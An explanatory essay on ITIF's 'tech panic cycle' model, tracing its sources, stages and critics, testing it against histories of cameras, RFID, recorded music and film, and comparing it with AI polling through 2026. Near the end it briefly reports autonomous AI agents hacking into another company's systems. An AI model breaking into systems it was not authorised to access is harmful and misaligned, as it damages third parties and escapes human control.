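# The tech panic cycle: ITIF's model of how fear of new technology rises and fades

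## What the model says and where it came from

The tech panic cycle is a model of how public fear of a new technology changes over time. Fear starts low, climbs to a peak once campaigners and the press take up the subject, and then declines as people use the technology and come to value it. Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, published the first version in September 2015. They called it the privacy panic cycle because it covered only fears that a technology would destroy privacy. In May 2023 Patrick Grady and Castro widened it to fears of every kind, renamed it the tech panic cycle and applied it to generative AI, systems that produce text, images or music from a user's prompt. Castro and his co-authors wrote both reports for policymakers, and in both they broadly argued that alarm about a new technology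 is a poor reason to regulate it.

ITIF was founded in 2006 and describes itself as nonpartisan. It holds that innovation is "almost always a force for good" and that public policy should nearly always err on the side of encouraging it. The 2023 report came from one of ITIF's seven policy centers, the Center for Data Innovation, which Castro heads (*About the Center*). Companies, foundations and individuals fund ITIF. *Our Supporters*, its undated list of those who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, includes Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, along with older media businesses such as Universal Music. Companies that sell the technologies in question support an institution that argues against regulating those technologies early. The list doesn't give individual sums, and because it covers a single undated year, it doesn't show who funded ITIF in 2015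 or 2023.

### The ideas it builds on

ITIF's model takes its shape from the hype cycle, a chart by the research and advisory firm Gartner of the expectations that surround a new technology. Henwood (2015) describes the phases of the hype cycle in *Panic in Privacy City*, a post on the blog of New Zealand's privacy regulator. Expectations rise to a "peak of inflated expectations", drop into a "trough of disillusionment", then recover along a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity". ITIF calls the panic cycle a corollary of the hype cycle and "far more pernicious" because, it argues, people have learned to see through marketing but not through warnings. Fear in ITIF's model rises once and declines, without the later recovery that expectations make in Gartner's chart.

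The word "panic" comes from sociology, where "moral panic" means public alarm about a supposed threat to social values that exceeds the harm. The classic text is Stanley Cohen's *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972). Adam Thierer, a policy researcher who later spoke at the launch of the 2015 report, applied the idea to technology. In *Techno-Panic Cycles and How the Latest Privacy Scare Fits In* (2011), an essay for the Technology Liberation Front, a blog opposed to internet regulation, he defined a technopanic as a moral panic about a specific technology rather than just the content it carries. He borrowed three marks of a technopanic from the media scholar Alice Marwick. It focuses on a new medium, treats young people's use of it as a sickness, and ends in attempts to regulate either the young or the producers. Thierer then dropped the requirement about the young, since the scare over online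 tracking that he was writing about had little to do with children. For him the effort to control the technology "is what really defines a true 'panic'". This test is loose, because it would also count a campaign for a well-founded rule as a panic.

Thierer also supplied the idea of a cycle. He counted a new panic roughly every three to five years since the 1980s, including panics over music lyrics, violent video games, internet pornography, browser cookies and online predators. He would have liked to think that education ended them, but leaned towards a more cynical explanation, that new panics simply crowd out old ones. Grady and Castro reused that phrase twelve years later.

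The Technology Liberation Front's *New ITIF Study on "Privacy Panics"* (2015), a review of the ITIF report, also uses the term "threat inflation". Security scholars Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall define it as an attempt by elites to create concern beyond what "a disinterested analysis would justify". Their definition makes explicit that somebody has to estimate the danger before anyone can call a fear excessive, which the word "panic" only implies.

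ITIF also took the label "privacy fundamentalists" from Alan Westin, a privacy researcher whose surveys sorted people by how much they worried about privacy. *Privacy Perceptions* (Kafalı, 2017), a set of university lecture slides, describes his 1990 and 1991 surveys. They asked four questions, about threats to personal privacy, prying businesses, government intrusion since Watergate and lost control over personal information. Three or four worried answers put a respondent in the high-concern group. Westin used "fundamentalists" for members of the public who generally distrusted organisations that ask for their data, but ITIF uses it for the campaigners who start an alarm, and sometimes writes "privacy advocates" instead. The Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, retold the cycle and went further, calling privacy fundamentalism itself a moral panic.

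### Four stages and three turning points

The stages and turning points kept their names from 2015 to 2023. *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023) gives the fuller account of who does what.

During Trusting Beginnings, hardly anyone outside the field knows the technology, so fear stays low. Engineers are working out what it can do, and innovators are looking for ways to sell it. The stage ends at the point of panic, when advocates raise the alarm. They have no misuse to point to yet, so, according to Grady and Castro, they "target imaginary harms rather than real ones", and a public that knows little about the technology believes them. Grady and Castro give the example of a claim by the digital-rights group Access Now that Microsoft had trained Vall-E, an unreleased speech generator, by secretly listening to users of its Teams software.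 The training data had in fact come from a public collection of audio recordings.

During Rising Panic, people with larger audiences join in. ITIF's press release *New Report Illustrates How Overheated Rhetoric Creates a 'Privacy Panic Cycle'* (2015) lists the media, policymakers and unnamed others. Grady and Castro add industries that feel threatened, which often take the lead. They say politicians repeat the fears in hearings and draft bills because the issue is hot, and journalists repeat them because frightening stories draw clicks. Competition for attention makes the claims more extreme until only the most outrageous survive. Fear then peaks at the height of hysteria, which can be recognised only after the decline has begun.

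In ITIF's *When Should We Hit the Panic Button on Privacy Concerns?* (2015), fear falls during the stage called Deflating Fears because consumers begin to use the technology and understand its benefits. Advocates keep issuing warnings, but with less effect, and an occasional scandal or new feature sets off a "micropanic". The stage ends at the point of practicality, when society has absorbed the technology and people no longer believe the warnings.

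ITIF's writers give several different reasons why they expect fear to fall. Castro usually says that people discover that what they feared has not happened. But ITIF (2016), commenting on a Pew survey, said that consumer acceptance "simply takes time". Castro and McQuinn also argued that attitudes adjust, and that social norms discourage practices that are "feasible but undesirable". People correct a mistake when they learn that a danger never existed, but not when they merely get used to it. And where disapproval kept a practice from spreading, the warnings may have helped to stop it.

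By the Moving On stage, the vast majority of consumers have stopped fearing the technology, and the old fears look ridiculous. Grady and Castro say that the people who raised the alarm sometimes join in the ridicule, but their example is a magazine, *Wired*, which ran Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in 2000 and a milder piece by Lucas Graves in 2008. Advocates turn to the next technology. As memories of the panic fade, the public becomes as easy to alarm as before, and the cycle starts again.

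### What lies behind the curve

ITIF draws the cycle as a curve of fear that rises quickly and then falls as the technology progresses. The curve is a sketch, not a plot of measurements. Grady and Castro reuse the 2015 drawing, and their text gives no unit of fear, no length for any stage and no data series for the curve. The stages vary enormously in length when they apply the model. The printed book stays in Trusting Beginnings from Gutenberg until the early nineteenth century, while generative AI passes through that stage in about eight years.

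The 2015 work included some counts. In *The Sky is Not Falling*, his slides for the launch, Castro (2015) showed the number of articles about the privacy of RFID tags (small radio chips that identify goods at a distance) for each two-year period from 2000 to 2015. These counts measure press attention, which can fall while readers are still worried. Four years earlier, Thierer had acknowledged in his Technology Liberation Front essay that it was "impossible to be scientific about this" and that there was no standard for measuring a panic's severity.

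The lack of an agreed measure matters most for technologies still in the middle of the cycle. Castro and McQuinn placed several on their curve in 2015. According to Henwood, behavioural advertising and facial recognition were near the top, while drones, wearable devices and the internet of things were still climbing. These placements are judgements, and a reader who thought facial recognition belonged elsewhere, or that concern about it would never fall, would have had no such measure to support the argument.

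### From the 2015 version to the 2023 version

| | Privacy panic cycle (2015) | Tech panic cycle (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn | Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro |
| Fears covered | Loss of privacy | Any, from lost jobs and corrupted morals to human extinction |
| Main past cases | Portable camera, transistor, RFID tags | Printed books, recorded sound, motion pictures |
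| Drivers of the panic | Privacy advocates, media, policymakers, privacy professionals | Elitism, legacy industries, antitech crusaders, news media |
| Advice | Keep hypothetical, speculative or unverified claims out of policy; act on clear harm | Pause new rules aimed at generative AI until the final stage; aim any necessary rules at actual harm |

Elitism is the most distinctive addition. Grady and Castro argue that each of the creative technologies they discuss gave the wider public access to something a few people had controlled, and that those few responded with disdain, as when respectable critics said that cheap novels demoralised the working class. Legacy industries are the businesses and trades that a new tool threatens. Grady and Castro list them as a cause but discuss them mostly through the history of recorded music. Antitech crusaders are critics who make their living from a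 sense of danger, through grants or book sales. As an example, the report cites the nearly $15 million that the funder Open Philanthropy gave between 2016 and 2020 to the nonprofit set up by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns that AI could end humanity. The last cause is the news media, which the report says compete to print the most outlandish claim.

These mostly explain why people would issue or spread a warning whether or not it was true. They give a reason to check the warning, but they can't show whether it is true. The same reasoning would apply to ITIF, because some of its donors stand to gain if regulation is delayed.

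ITIF's advice to policymakers changed substantially between 2015 and 2023, from waiting for evidence of harm to waiting for a later stage of the cycle. In 2015, ITIF argued that fear slows the adoption of useful products, citing the seven in ten consumers who said that privacy concerns would keep them from using Google Glass, a head-mounted computer. It also argued that fear leads to bad policy, such as American delays in introducing smart meters and electronic identification. It advised policymakers to ignore speculation and intervene when there was clear evidence of harm. In 2023, Grady and Castro advised them to "hit pause" on legislation directly targeting generative AI until the technology reaches the Moving On stage.

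The two tests can conflict. If solid evidence of harm turned up while fear was still rising, the 2015 rule would let a legislature act at once, but the 2023 rule would seem to make it wait. Grady and Castro also say that necessary rules should target actual harms, but they leave unclear whether such a rule could be passed during the pause. The pause might also never end. The final stage begins when people stop believing the warnings, so it would never arrive if the warnings were correct and people kept believing them for that reason. Grady and Castro grant that many past concerns were legitimate and that society and markets often adapted to reduce the risk, which makes the advice to wait for the fear to pass harder to follow.

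### Thierer's review and Castro's answer

Thierer, by then a senior research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, published his Technology Liberation Front review the day after the launch. He called the report an important contribution with a useful framework. His main complaint was that Castro and McQuinn never say what privacy harm would be serious enough to be "worth actually panicking over". He thought some harm must deserve special concern, but included himself among those who had failed to specify it, since the field has trouble defining privacy harm. The objection is central to the model because identifying an overreaction requires some account of what the right reaction would have been.

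He also thought the report blamed the wrong people. Castro and McQuinn had written that privacy professionals, whom businesses pay to manage privacy risks, have "a vested interest in inflating the perceived privacy risk" of new technologies. Thierer had worked with many members of the main professional body, the International Association of Privacy Professionals, and found that most of them spent their time dealing with urgent problems, often inside large technology companies. His smaller criticisms were that the report lumped moderate advocacy groups with extreme ones and offered no way to counter a panic. He suggested education, tools that let users protect themselves, and existing law, including private lawsuits and Federal Trade Commission action against deceptive practices.

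According to ITIF's account of the launch discussion, all the panelists agreed that government uses of technology called for more care. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a technology trade association, said that market forces would address privacy concerns about private products but not about government uses. Morgan Reed of the App Association feared that officials might cite the report to justify their own privacy violations. The panelists' caution is in tension with the report, which counted the delay of electronic identification among the harms of panic.

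Thierer told the meeting that advocates and policymakers needed a better way to decide when to hit the "panic button". Castro replied that he did not mean to vilify privacy fundamentalists, who "serve an important role in identifying consumer harm". He wanted them to focus more on realised harm, which has already happened, and less on anticipated harm. He also wanted them to take problems to the company concerned before going to the public.

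This gives Thierer a threshold of sorts, but it depends on when a harm occurs, not on how bad it is. Waiting does little harm when the problem is a confusing privacy policy that a company can rewrite in a week, but it does more when the damage is severe or hard to undo. In *Panic in Privacy City*, Henwood objects that anticipation is an ordinary part of managing risk, since businesses and governments record grave but unlikely dangers in risk registers before they happen. He cites the then-recent hack of a Jeep, which he describes as a deliberate demonstration by researchers after years of unheeded security warnings. He argues that such warnings show designers where the dangers are, and that good privacy work means building products so that the fears do not come true.

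## Do past technologies fit the curve, and why did the fear fade?

ITIF supports its model with the histories of six technologies: the portable camera, the transistor, RFID tags, printed books, recorded sound and film. In all six, loud alarm faded and the technology became ordinary. ITIF also concludes that the fear faded because it was mistaken. Dire warnings about privacy "routinely fail to materialize", according to ITIF's *The Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015). The histories are good evidence that alarm fades, but the evidence they give that it was mistaken is much less consistent.

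### The case for the curve

The 1888 Kodak made it easy to photograph people without their consent. Earlier cameras required the subject to hold a pose for a minute or more. George Eastman's fitted in the hand and cost $25, which was a lot then but less than older equipment. The business blog Empoprise-BI reprints ITIF's account of the reaction. The *Hartford Courant* warned that a "sedate citizen" could no longer be silly in public without his Sunday school children seeing the picture. The *Hawaiian Gazette* called the "Kodak fiend" "merciless and omnipresent". Theodore Roosevelt, in his first week as president, told a boy who tried to photograph him that he ought to be ashamed of himself. One beach resort banned Kodaks, as did the Washington Monument for a time, according to a history quoted in the blog post *Camera fiends*. Even so, by 1905 Eastman's company had sold 1.2 million of the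 cameras and persuaded nearly a third of Americans to take up photography, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How the Rise of the Camera Launched a Fight*.

Grady and Castro's cases include more absurd fears. Printers could produce 480 pages an hour at the start of the nineteenth century and 90,000 by its end, and cheap novels became plentiful. Newspapers blamed the novels for suicides and murders, and one reported that an 11-year-old had gone to an asylum for repeating lines from a story. By the early twentieth century, critics were warning about little more than reading in bed. In 1952 the *Vancouver Sun* lamented that a third of British children could not read, and blamed films, television and radio. Headlines in the 1920s blamed jazz for delinquency, suicide and murder, and a Heidelberg physician linked the jazz age to tooth decay. Herbert Samuel, Britain's Home Secretary in 1916 and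 again in 1932, first attributed the rise in juvenile crime largely to "demoralising" films, but later told Parliament that cinema on the whole prevented more crime than it caused.

These are the best examples of fears that were simply wrong, such as the fear that jazz rots teeth. But the clippings are weak evidence of how afraid people were, because Grady and Castro chose them to illustrate the curve and several read like jokes, including an 1878 suggestion in the *New York Times* that somebody should deal with Thomas Edison using "a hemp rope". The clippings show that newspapers printed alarming things about novels and phonographs, but not how many readers believed them.

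RFID is the only case for which ITIF offers a count, the chart of press articles that Castro showed at the 2015 launch. *Radio-Frequency Identification*, a history by the communication scholar Frith, independently supports a rise and fall. It reports that Google searches for RFID peaked around 2007 and that the most prominent protests took place in the mid-2000s. The ACLU's *RFID Position Statement* warned that companies could hide tags in objects and documents without the owner's knowledge, and that readers could detect even tags without batteries from as far as 20 to 30 feet away. In 2004 the ACLU joined a coalition of 39 groups that opposed RFID chips in passports. The chips went into passports anyway, and public attention has since almost disappeared.

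The RFID case fits ITIF's curve, but the timing of that decline doesn't fit ITIF's explanation, which is that people calm down because they use the technology and discover its benefits. Frith points out that the protests over tagged goods died down before shops had adopted the tags widely. When item-level tagging later began to spread, it drew a small fraction of the attention that the early trials had.

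Later writers sometimes credit the 2015 report with proving more than it could. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) cites it as showing that technologies from early cameras to drones and wearables typically went through panic cycles before people accepted them. But in 2015, Castro and McQuinn placed drones and wearables still on the rising part of the curve.

### Scholars who see a similar pattern

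Several writers not involved in ITIF's reports have also found recurring panics. *Social media and moral panics*, a sociology paper, lists panics over penny dreadfuls, pinball machines, comic books and the violent home videos that the British press called "video nasties". *Dream machine* (2026), a book about the creative economy, describes five stages of resistance to new creative tools. The first is ridicule, as when a reviewer dismissed an early drum machine as "toy robot drums", and the second is moral panic.

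*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) gives the most developed account. Psychologist Amy Orben starts with Mary Preston, a paediatrician who in 1941 studied hundreds of children and judged more than half of them severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Orben sees the same worry return with comic books, television, video games and social media, and divides the cycle into four stages. First, a society becomes alarmed about a technology, usually on behalf of the young. Second, politicians gain credit for taking the alarm seriously and hand the problem to scientists. Third, the scientists, who have no shared theory from work on the previous technology, start again with crude questions, such as whether radio as a whole harms children as a whole. Fourth, a newer technology arrives before they reach useful answers, and attention moves to that.

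Orben agrees with ITIF that similar fears recur and that later generations find them funny. But she thinks fears fade because people move on to a new worry, not because evidence settles the old one. A fear that fades this way may have been right or wrong. She also expects that someone will eventually invent a technology that does serious harm. Drawing on David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), she argues that by the time a technology's bad effects are clear, society has built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. She therefore wants governments to act earlier, on incomplete evidence, with policies that they monitor and can easily correct. Grady and Castro give nearly the opposite advice, which is to wait for the last stage of the cycle.

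Orben has since gone further. In a *Science* paper summarised by the University of Cambridge, she and J. Nathan Matias argue that technology companies use the slow pace of research to resist regulation. They propose lowering the standard of evidence needed to start testing remedies when a company obstructs independent study. Citing Orben's cycle in support of ITIF's conclusions therefore means omitting her position on regulation.

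Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, is closer to ITIF's view. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes a sequence of wonder, fear and legislation that runs from the printing press through the elevator to ChatGPT, and argues that courts can handle most new technology with old, general law. But unlike ITIF's model, which ends in calm, Dickinson's sequence ends in legislation. If panics often produce laws, those laws may be one reason the fear fades. Grady and Castro say that policymakers were unlikely to do much to restrict the earlier creative technologies, yet their history of film describes politicians "heavily regulating" it.

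### What the Pew comparison can bear

Surveys should be better evidence than newspaper clippings, which can't show what the public thought. In 2016 the Pew Research Center asked Americans about six hypothetical bargains in which they would give up personal information for some benefit. ITIF's *Pew Survey Offers Further Evidence of the Privacy Panic Cycle* found support for the cycle in the answers. People were more willing to accept familiar things, such as workplace cameras and loyalty cards, than newer ones, such as smart thermostats and devices that report on a driver to an insurer. Concern about the familiar things also seemed to have dropped since earlier surveys.

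| | Earlier survey | Pew, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras at work, to catch theft | 2005: 15% agreed with employers using them, 43% disagreed | 54% found them acceptable, 24% did not |
| Supermarket loyalty cards | 2004: 52% worried about how much information supermarkets collected | 32% found the exchange of data for savings unacceptable |

ITIF concedes that the surveys used different methods and are not "apples-to-apples comparisons", but says they can still reveal trends. The two loyalty-card surveys can't show much of a trend, because the 2004 question was about worry and the 2016 question was about whether a discount made the trade-off acceptable. A shopper who was worried but took the discount would count as concerned in 2004 and content in 2016 without having changed her mind.

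The camera figures look more comparable, since both concern theft at work, and the gap between them is large. But 42% of the 2005 sample neither agreed nor disagreed, while 22% of Pew's gave neither answer, which suggests that the surveys offered different answer choices. Differences between the samples could explain more of the gap. The scenarios for old and new technologies also differed in more than age. A thermostat collects data inside the home and a loyalty card records groceries, so people might object more to the thermostat however long it had been around.

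ITIF made a testable prediction that if Pew repeated the survey in a few years, concern about the newer technologies would have fallen. A drop in concern among comparable samples asked the same questions would be evidence of a trend, but it would show only that people had become more accepting, not whether they were right to.

### Three reasons a fear can fade

Fear of a technology may fade because the danger was never real. It may also fade because somebody reduced the danger, by passing a law, changing a product or shaming the people who misused it, or because what people feared happened and they got used to it. The warning was a false alarm only in the first case. To tell the cases apart, one has to ask whether what people predicted happened, and whether anything changed between the warning and when the fear faded.

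People feared that the Kodak would lead strangers to photograph them without asking, and strangers did and still do. It's hard to call that central prediction false, although some of the language was exaggerated and society coped well with the camera.

In December 1890, two years after the Kodak went on sale, the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published *The Right to Privacy* in the *Harvard Law Review*. They complained that "instantaneous photographs and newspaper enterprise" had invaded private and domestic life. They mainly targeted press gossip, but they wanted the law to restrain photographers too. They argued that courts already stopped people from publishing someone else's private letters, even letters with no literary or commercial value. Property couldn't explain that protection, in their view, so it had to rest on a broader right "to be let alone", which judges could extend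 to pictures.

New York's highest court declined to recognise a right to privacy in 1902, when it ruled against Abigail Roberson, a young woman who had found her portrait on advertisements for flour. After a public outcry, the state legislature passed a privacy law at its next session. In *193 N.Y. 223* (1908), the court had "little doubt" that its earlier opinion had prompted the law. The narrow statute made it a crime to use a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent, according to the law firm Herrick's *A Historical Retrospective on New York’s Right of Privacy Law*. Georgia's supreme court soon recognised such a right, and courts in almost every other state followed, according to *How the Rise of the Camera Launched a Fight*. Jessica Lake, who also wrote *Kodak Camera*, has shown that women brought many of the important cases, over unauthorised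 pictures of their faces and bodies. New York still has its law, and the current text in Counsel Stack's *Right of privacy* (2026) also covers a person's likeness and voice.

The 1903 law dealt with a real abuse, but it can't explain why people stopped minding the Kodak fiend, because it didn't stop a stranger from taking an embarrassing snapshot at the beach and showing it to his friends. Manners and local bans may have restrained him a little, but it seems that people mostly got used to him, and many bought cameras themselves. ITIF itself describes habituation when it says that people now carry phones with cameras and "do not give it a second thought."

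In *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, Protzko and Schooler (2023) gave 1,500 American adults a list of 24 technologies and social changes and asked which were corrupting the young and which the respondents had grown up with. People were 56% more likely to call something corrupting if they hadn't grown up with it. Of those who grew up without heavy metal music, 17% thought it corrupting, against 10% of those who grew up with it. The finding is largely correlational, and Protzko and Schooler say it has no bearing on whether any of the 24 is harmful. It does mean that a fear could fade without anybody changing their mind, as people who grew up with the technology replace people who didn't.

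The legal response to the transistor was much stronger. Transistors made microphones and transmitters small enough to hide, and the resulting fear of bugging was well founded. Samuel Dash's *The Eavesdroppers* (1959) documented widespread eavesdropping by police and private investigators. In 1968 Congress made it a federal crime to intercept private conversations with a device unless one party consented or a court had approved it. The same law banned the manufacture and sale of equipment designed mainly for secret listening. Nobody can say exactly how much bugging the law prevented, but it banned much of what people feared, so a later decline in concern is poor evidence that the fear was unfounded.

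By Grady and Castro's own account, musicians' fear of recorded sound subsided after they had won some compensation. The composer John Philip Sousa complained in 1906 that machines copied a composer's work by the thousand without payment, which Grady and Castro accept was a legitimate point. Congress responded in 1909 by giving composers a fee for each mechanical copy. Performers were still unprotected, and in 1942 the American Federation of Musicians stopped its members from making records. The public opposed the union, with 73% in one poll wanting legal action. After a Senate hearing, the union agreed to wind down the ban in return for royalties, and Grady and Castro date the calm from that settlement.

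Grady and Castro also call the fear of lost jobs "clearly unfounded", because recordings did not replace live shows, and they note that live music now earns far more in the United States than it did in the 1970s. This shows that the trade survived, but not that the worried musicians kept their work. Talking pictures had already put cinema orchestras out of business. A 1942 study that Grady and Castro cite found that recordings filled 55.9% of music airtime on 796 American radio stations.

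Film is harder to classify because censorship may have kept it from doing harm. Samuel's change of mind looks like an admission that the danger had never been real, but the films of 1932 had passed a censor. The British Board of Film Censors started in 1913 with two rules, no nudity and no depiction of Christ, and had seven by 1926. It banned the gangster film *The Public Enemy*, and some local authorities went further and banned *Scarface*. American studios had adopted a code that required films to promote good behaviour. Lifting a restriction is one way to test whether it was holding a danger back. Britain has since relaxed the censorship it imposed during the scare over "video nasties", and many of those films now seem tame. This supports ITIF's view, although viewers who have become used to violence would also find them tame.

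### Whether the scares did some good

If fear of a technology sometimes fades because society responded to it, the people who raised the alarm may deserve part of the credit. Henwood, on the New Zealand regulator's blog, argued that panics are "not simply unfulfilled prophecies" but part of how societies arrive at privacy laws and norms. He thinks the warnings help move a technology from the peak of alarm to a point where most people are comfortable with it. Slaw's *Privacy Panic Cycle*, a short response from a Canadian legal site, argued more mildly that such panics are common, but that one still has to compare the new risks with those of existing technology before calling the fears baseless.

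RFID is a fair test of Henwood's claim. ITIF's *RFID Readily Forced Information Distortion* (2013) called the fear that driver's licences with RFID chips would be used to track people "completely without grounds". In retail, however, protests changed what companies did. Benetton ended a trial in 2003 after a campaign by a consumer group called CASPIAN, and Walmart dropped a "smart shelf" that photographed customers as they picked up goods. At least four American states banned compulsory chip implants, and the industry's main trade publication started a regular column on privacy. Frith suggests that the protests may have scared companies into better practices, which would explain why retail had seen no major RFID scandal in about ten years. He also suggests that people may have stopped worrying about the tags because they had accepted worse tracking by phones and browsers, which made the tags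 seem quaint. He says it's impossible to know which explanation is right.

*The Doomers Were Right* (2025), an essay by the blogger algon33, disputes the idea of a false alarm more directly. It argues that the fears people usually cite as silly came true. Machines did put textile workers out of work, writing did weaken the habit of memorising long poems, and coffee shops did become breeding grounds for revolution. Some of this is only assertion, such as the claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. The blogger also concedes that the people who gave the warnings got many details wrong, and thinks the benefits were worth the losses. The essay's best point is that people who grew up after a change decide whether it was worth it, and they have largely lost the values of those who warned against it. Someone who prized reciting epic poetry, for example,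 would not have agreed that books turned out fine.

Fears fade at least partly because, as Grady and Castro point out, society and markets often adapt. If a fear doesn't come true, they write, that "does not mean there were no risks in the first place". Adaptation can happen without a law. ITIF recounts that at the launch of the 2015 report, Morgan Reed of the App Association described a backlash against Spotify over a new privacy statement that didn't say why the company wanted access to users' data. Many of the fears subsided once Spotify explained why.

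The answer is reasonable, but it means abandoning the claim that fading fear shows the fear was unfounded. It also doesn't explain what prompted the adaptation. Spotify explained itself because people had complained, and Benetton stopped its trial because of protests.

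## How the model has been used on AI, and whether fear of AI has followed it

ITIF was already calling fear of AI a panic when its model covered only privacy. Its Luddite Award for 2015, an annual prize for the worst anti-technology ideas, went to "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse". The alarmists won 27% of a month-long public vote on ten nominees, beating campaigners for a ban on "killer robots" and California's governor, who had vetoed RFID chips in driver's licences. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, singled out Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. He said neither man was a Luddite, but that their "sci-fi doomsday scenarios" would spook the public and policymakers and erode support for AI research.

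Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, replied on 24 December 2015, while the vote was still open. In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (Russell and Tegmark, 2015), they pointed out that thousands of AI researchers had signed the open letters ITIF was objecting to. They added that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener had also warned about superhuman machines, and argued that calling them Luddites would make the word meaningless. ITIF had said that such machines were "a long, long way off" and that this should not be debatable. Russell and Tegmark replied that researchers' estimates varied widely in surveys, and that work on the hardest safety questions should start early because answering them might take decades.

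They also answered Atkinson on funding, and the figures supported them. AI investment had reached record levels during two years of public argument about the risks, including a billion dollars for OpenAI. They wrote that the movement did not aim to slow AI research, but in 2023 Tegmark's institute organised an open letter asking for a pause.

### Hagemann's two forecasts

Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center applied the cycle to AI in *The Creeping Hysteria Over Artificial Intelligence* (April 2017). He started from a Morning Consult poll of 2,200 American adults, in which 73% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans wanted national regulation of AI. Crediting Adam Thierer, he placed AI in the "rising panic" stage and said the peak was probably coming "sooner than a lot of people expect". The poll is weak evidence of panic, because people can want rules for a technology without being frightened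 of it, and Hagemann himself wished he knew why people answered as they did.

Three months later, Musk urged a meeting of US state governors to regulate AI pre-emptively. Hagemann (2017), in *Have We Reached Peak AI Hysteria?*, took this as a sign of a "full blown AI techno-panic" and concluded that "we're probably on the cusp of a period of deflating dread". That forecast looks wrong. YouGov (2023) had been asking people in Britain about threats to human survival for six years when the share who named AI as a top threat suddenly rose by ten points.

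### Where the 2023 report put generative AI

Grady and Castro date the start of the cycle to 2014, when Ian Goodfellow proposed generating images by setting two neural networks against each other. They place the next eight years in the Trusting Beginnings stage. Deepfakes bothered people from 2017, and fake videos of Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-Un went viral, but Grady and Castro judge that fear generally stayed low. The early panic came in 2022, when an artist won a state fair competition with an AI-generated picture and other artists began to protest. That year, a Google employee also claimed that a chatbot had become sentient, which Grady and Castro think crowded out researchers' serious discussion of bias and misinformation. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and headlines such as the *Daily Star*'s "ATTACK OF THE PSYCHO CHATBOT" followed.

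Hagemann placed AI at the height of hysteria in 2017, while Grady and Castro place generative AI in the calm first stage for that same year. The two placements don't strictly contradict each other, because Hagemann was writing about AI in general and Grady and Castro about one branch of it. But anyone applying the model can start the cycle over by choosing a narrower technology.

Grady and Castro cite politicians as well as the press as evidence of Rising Panic. Members of the European Parliament drafted amendments that treated text generators as high-risk, and Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in March 2023. Grady and Castro treat the open letter calling for a pause, which more than 25,000 people had signed, mainly as another symptom of panic. They note that Musk signed it and set up a rival AI lab within a month, and they wonder whether he only wanted to slow his competitors.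 They also say the letter echoed earlier scares when it asked about nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They say little about the merits of a pause, except that adversaries would use it to push ahead. They reject the comparison between AI and nuclear war, but add "at least not anytime soon", which allows that the comparison could become fair later.

They judged that the panic was at the Rising Panic stage and "not yet at the height of hysteria", and used this to argue for holding off on new rules. ITIF's press release, *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the “Height of Hysteria”*, made the peak sound close.

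Several of the report's corrections were fair. *Vice* announced that 80% of American workers' jobs would be affected, but the research found that about 80% of workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected. Senator Christopher Murphy said that ChatGPT "decided to teach itself" chemistry, which it had not. The report also corrected the linguist Noam Chomsky for underrating the technology. He had claimed that chatbots would miss one of the two meanings of "John is too stubborn to talk to", but Grady and Castro reported that ChatGPT recognised both.

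Some of what they said about the systems' limits is now out of date. They explained Murphy's mistake by saying that ChatGPT was "only parroting pre-existing writing", but language models have since proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so they can't have copied the proofs. They also dismissed a warning that chatbots would be like "A.I. agents" spreading disinformation, arguing that any disinformation would come from people using a tool. Barrett (2026) reports in *Making Sense of AI Dread?* that in July 2026 swarms of autonomous agents created by OpenAI hacked into another company's systems. This wasn't disinformation, but it's no longer safe to assume that a person directs everything an AI system does. ITIF's press release did list new cybersecurity threats among the real risks. A fear that is imaginary when a report is published can become realistic within three years if the technology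 improves quickly enough.

### Use has grown and concern has not fallen

The model predicts that fear declines as people use a technology and see its benefits. Americans are using AI more. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February that about half of adults used chatbots and 24% did so daily. The share using ChatGPT had more than doubled since 2023, although Pew changed the wording of that question. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, while the share who never used AI fell from 33% to 27%.

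Attitudes are harder to follow because, as Our World in Data notes, most surveys of opinion on AI are snapshots, but a few pollsters have repeated a question. The longest series here is in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Gallup, in a survey with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Quinnipiac University Poll asks whether AI does more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). YouGov asks how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The YouGov figure for late 2024 comes from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, and YouGov's *Liberals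 are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* splits the 2026 results by ideology.

| Answer (US adults) | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
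| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 36% (late 2024) | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives (September 2026) |

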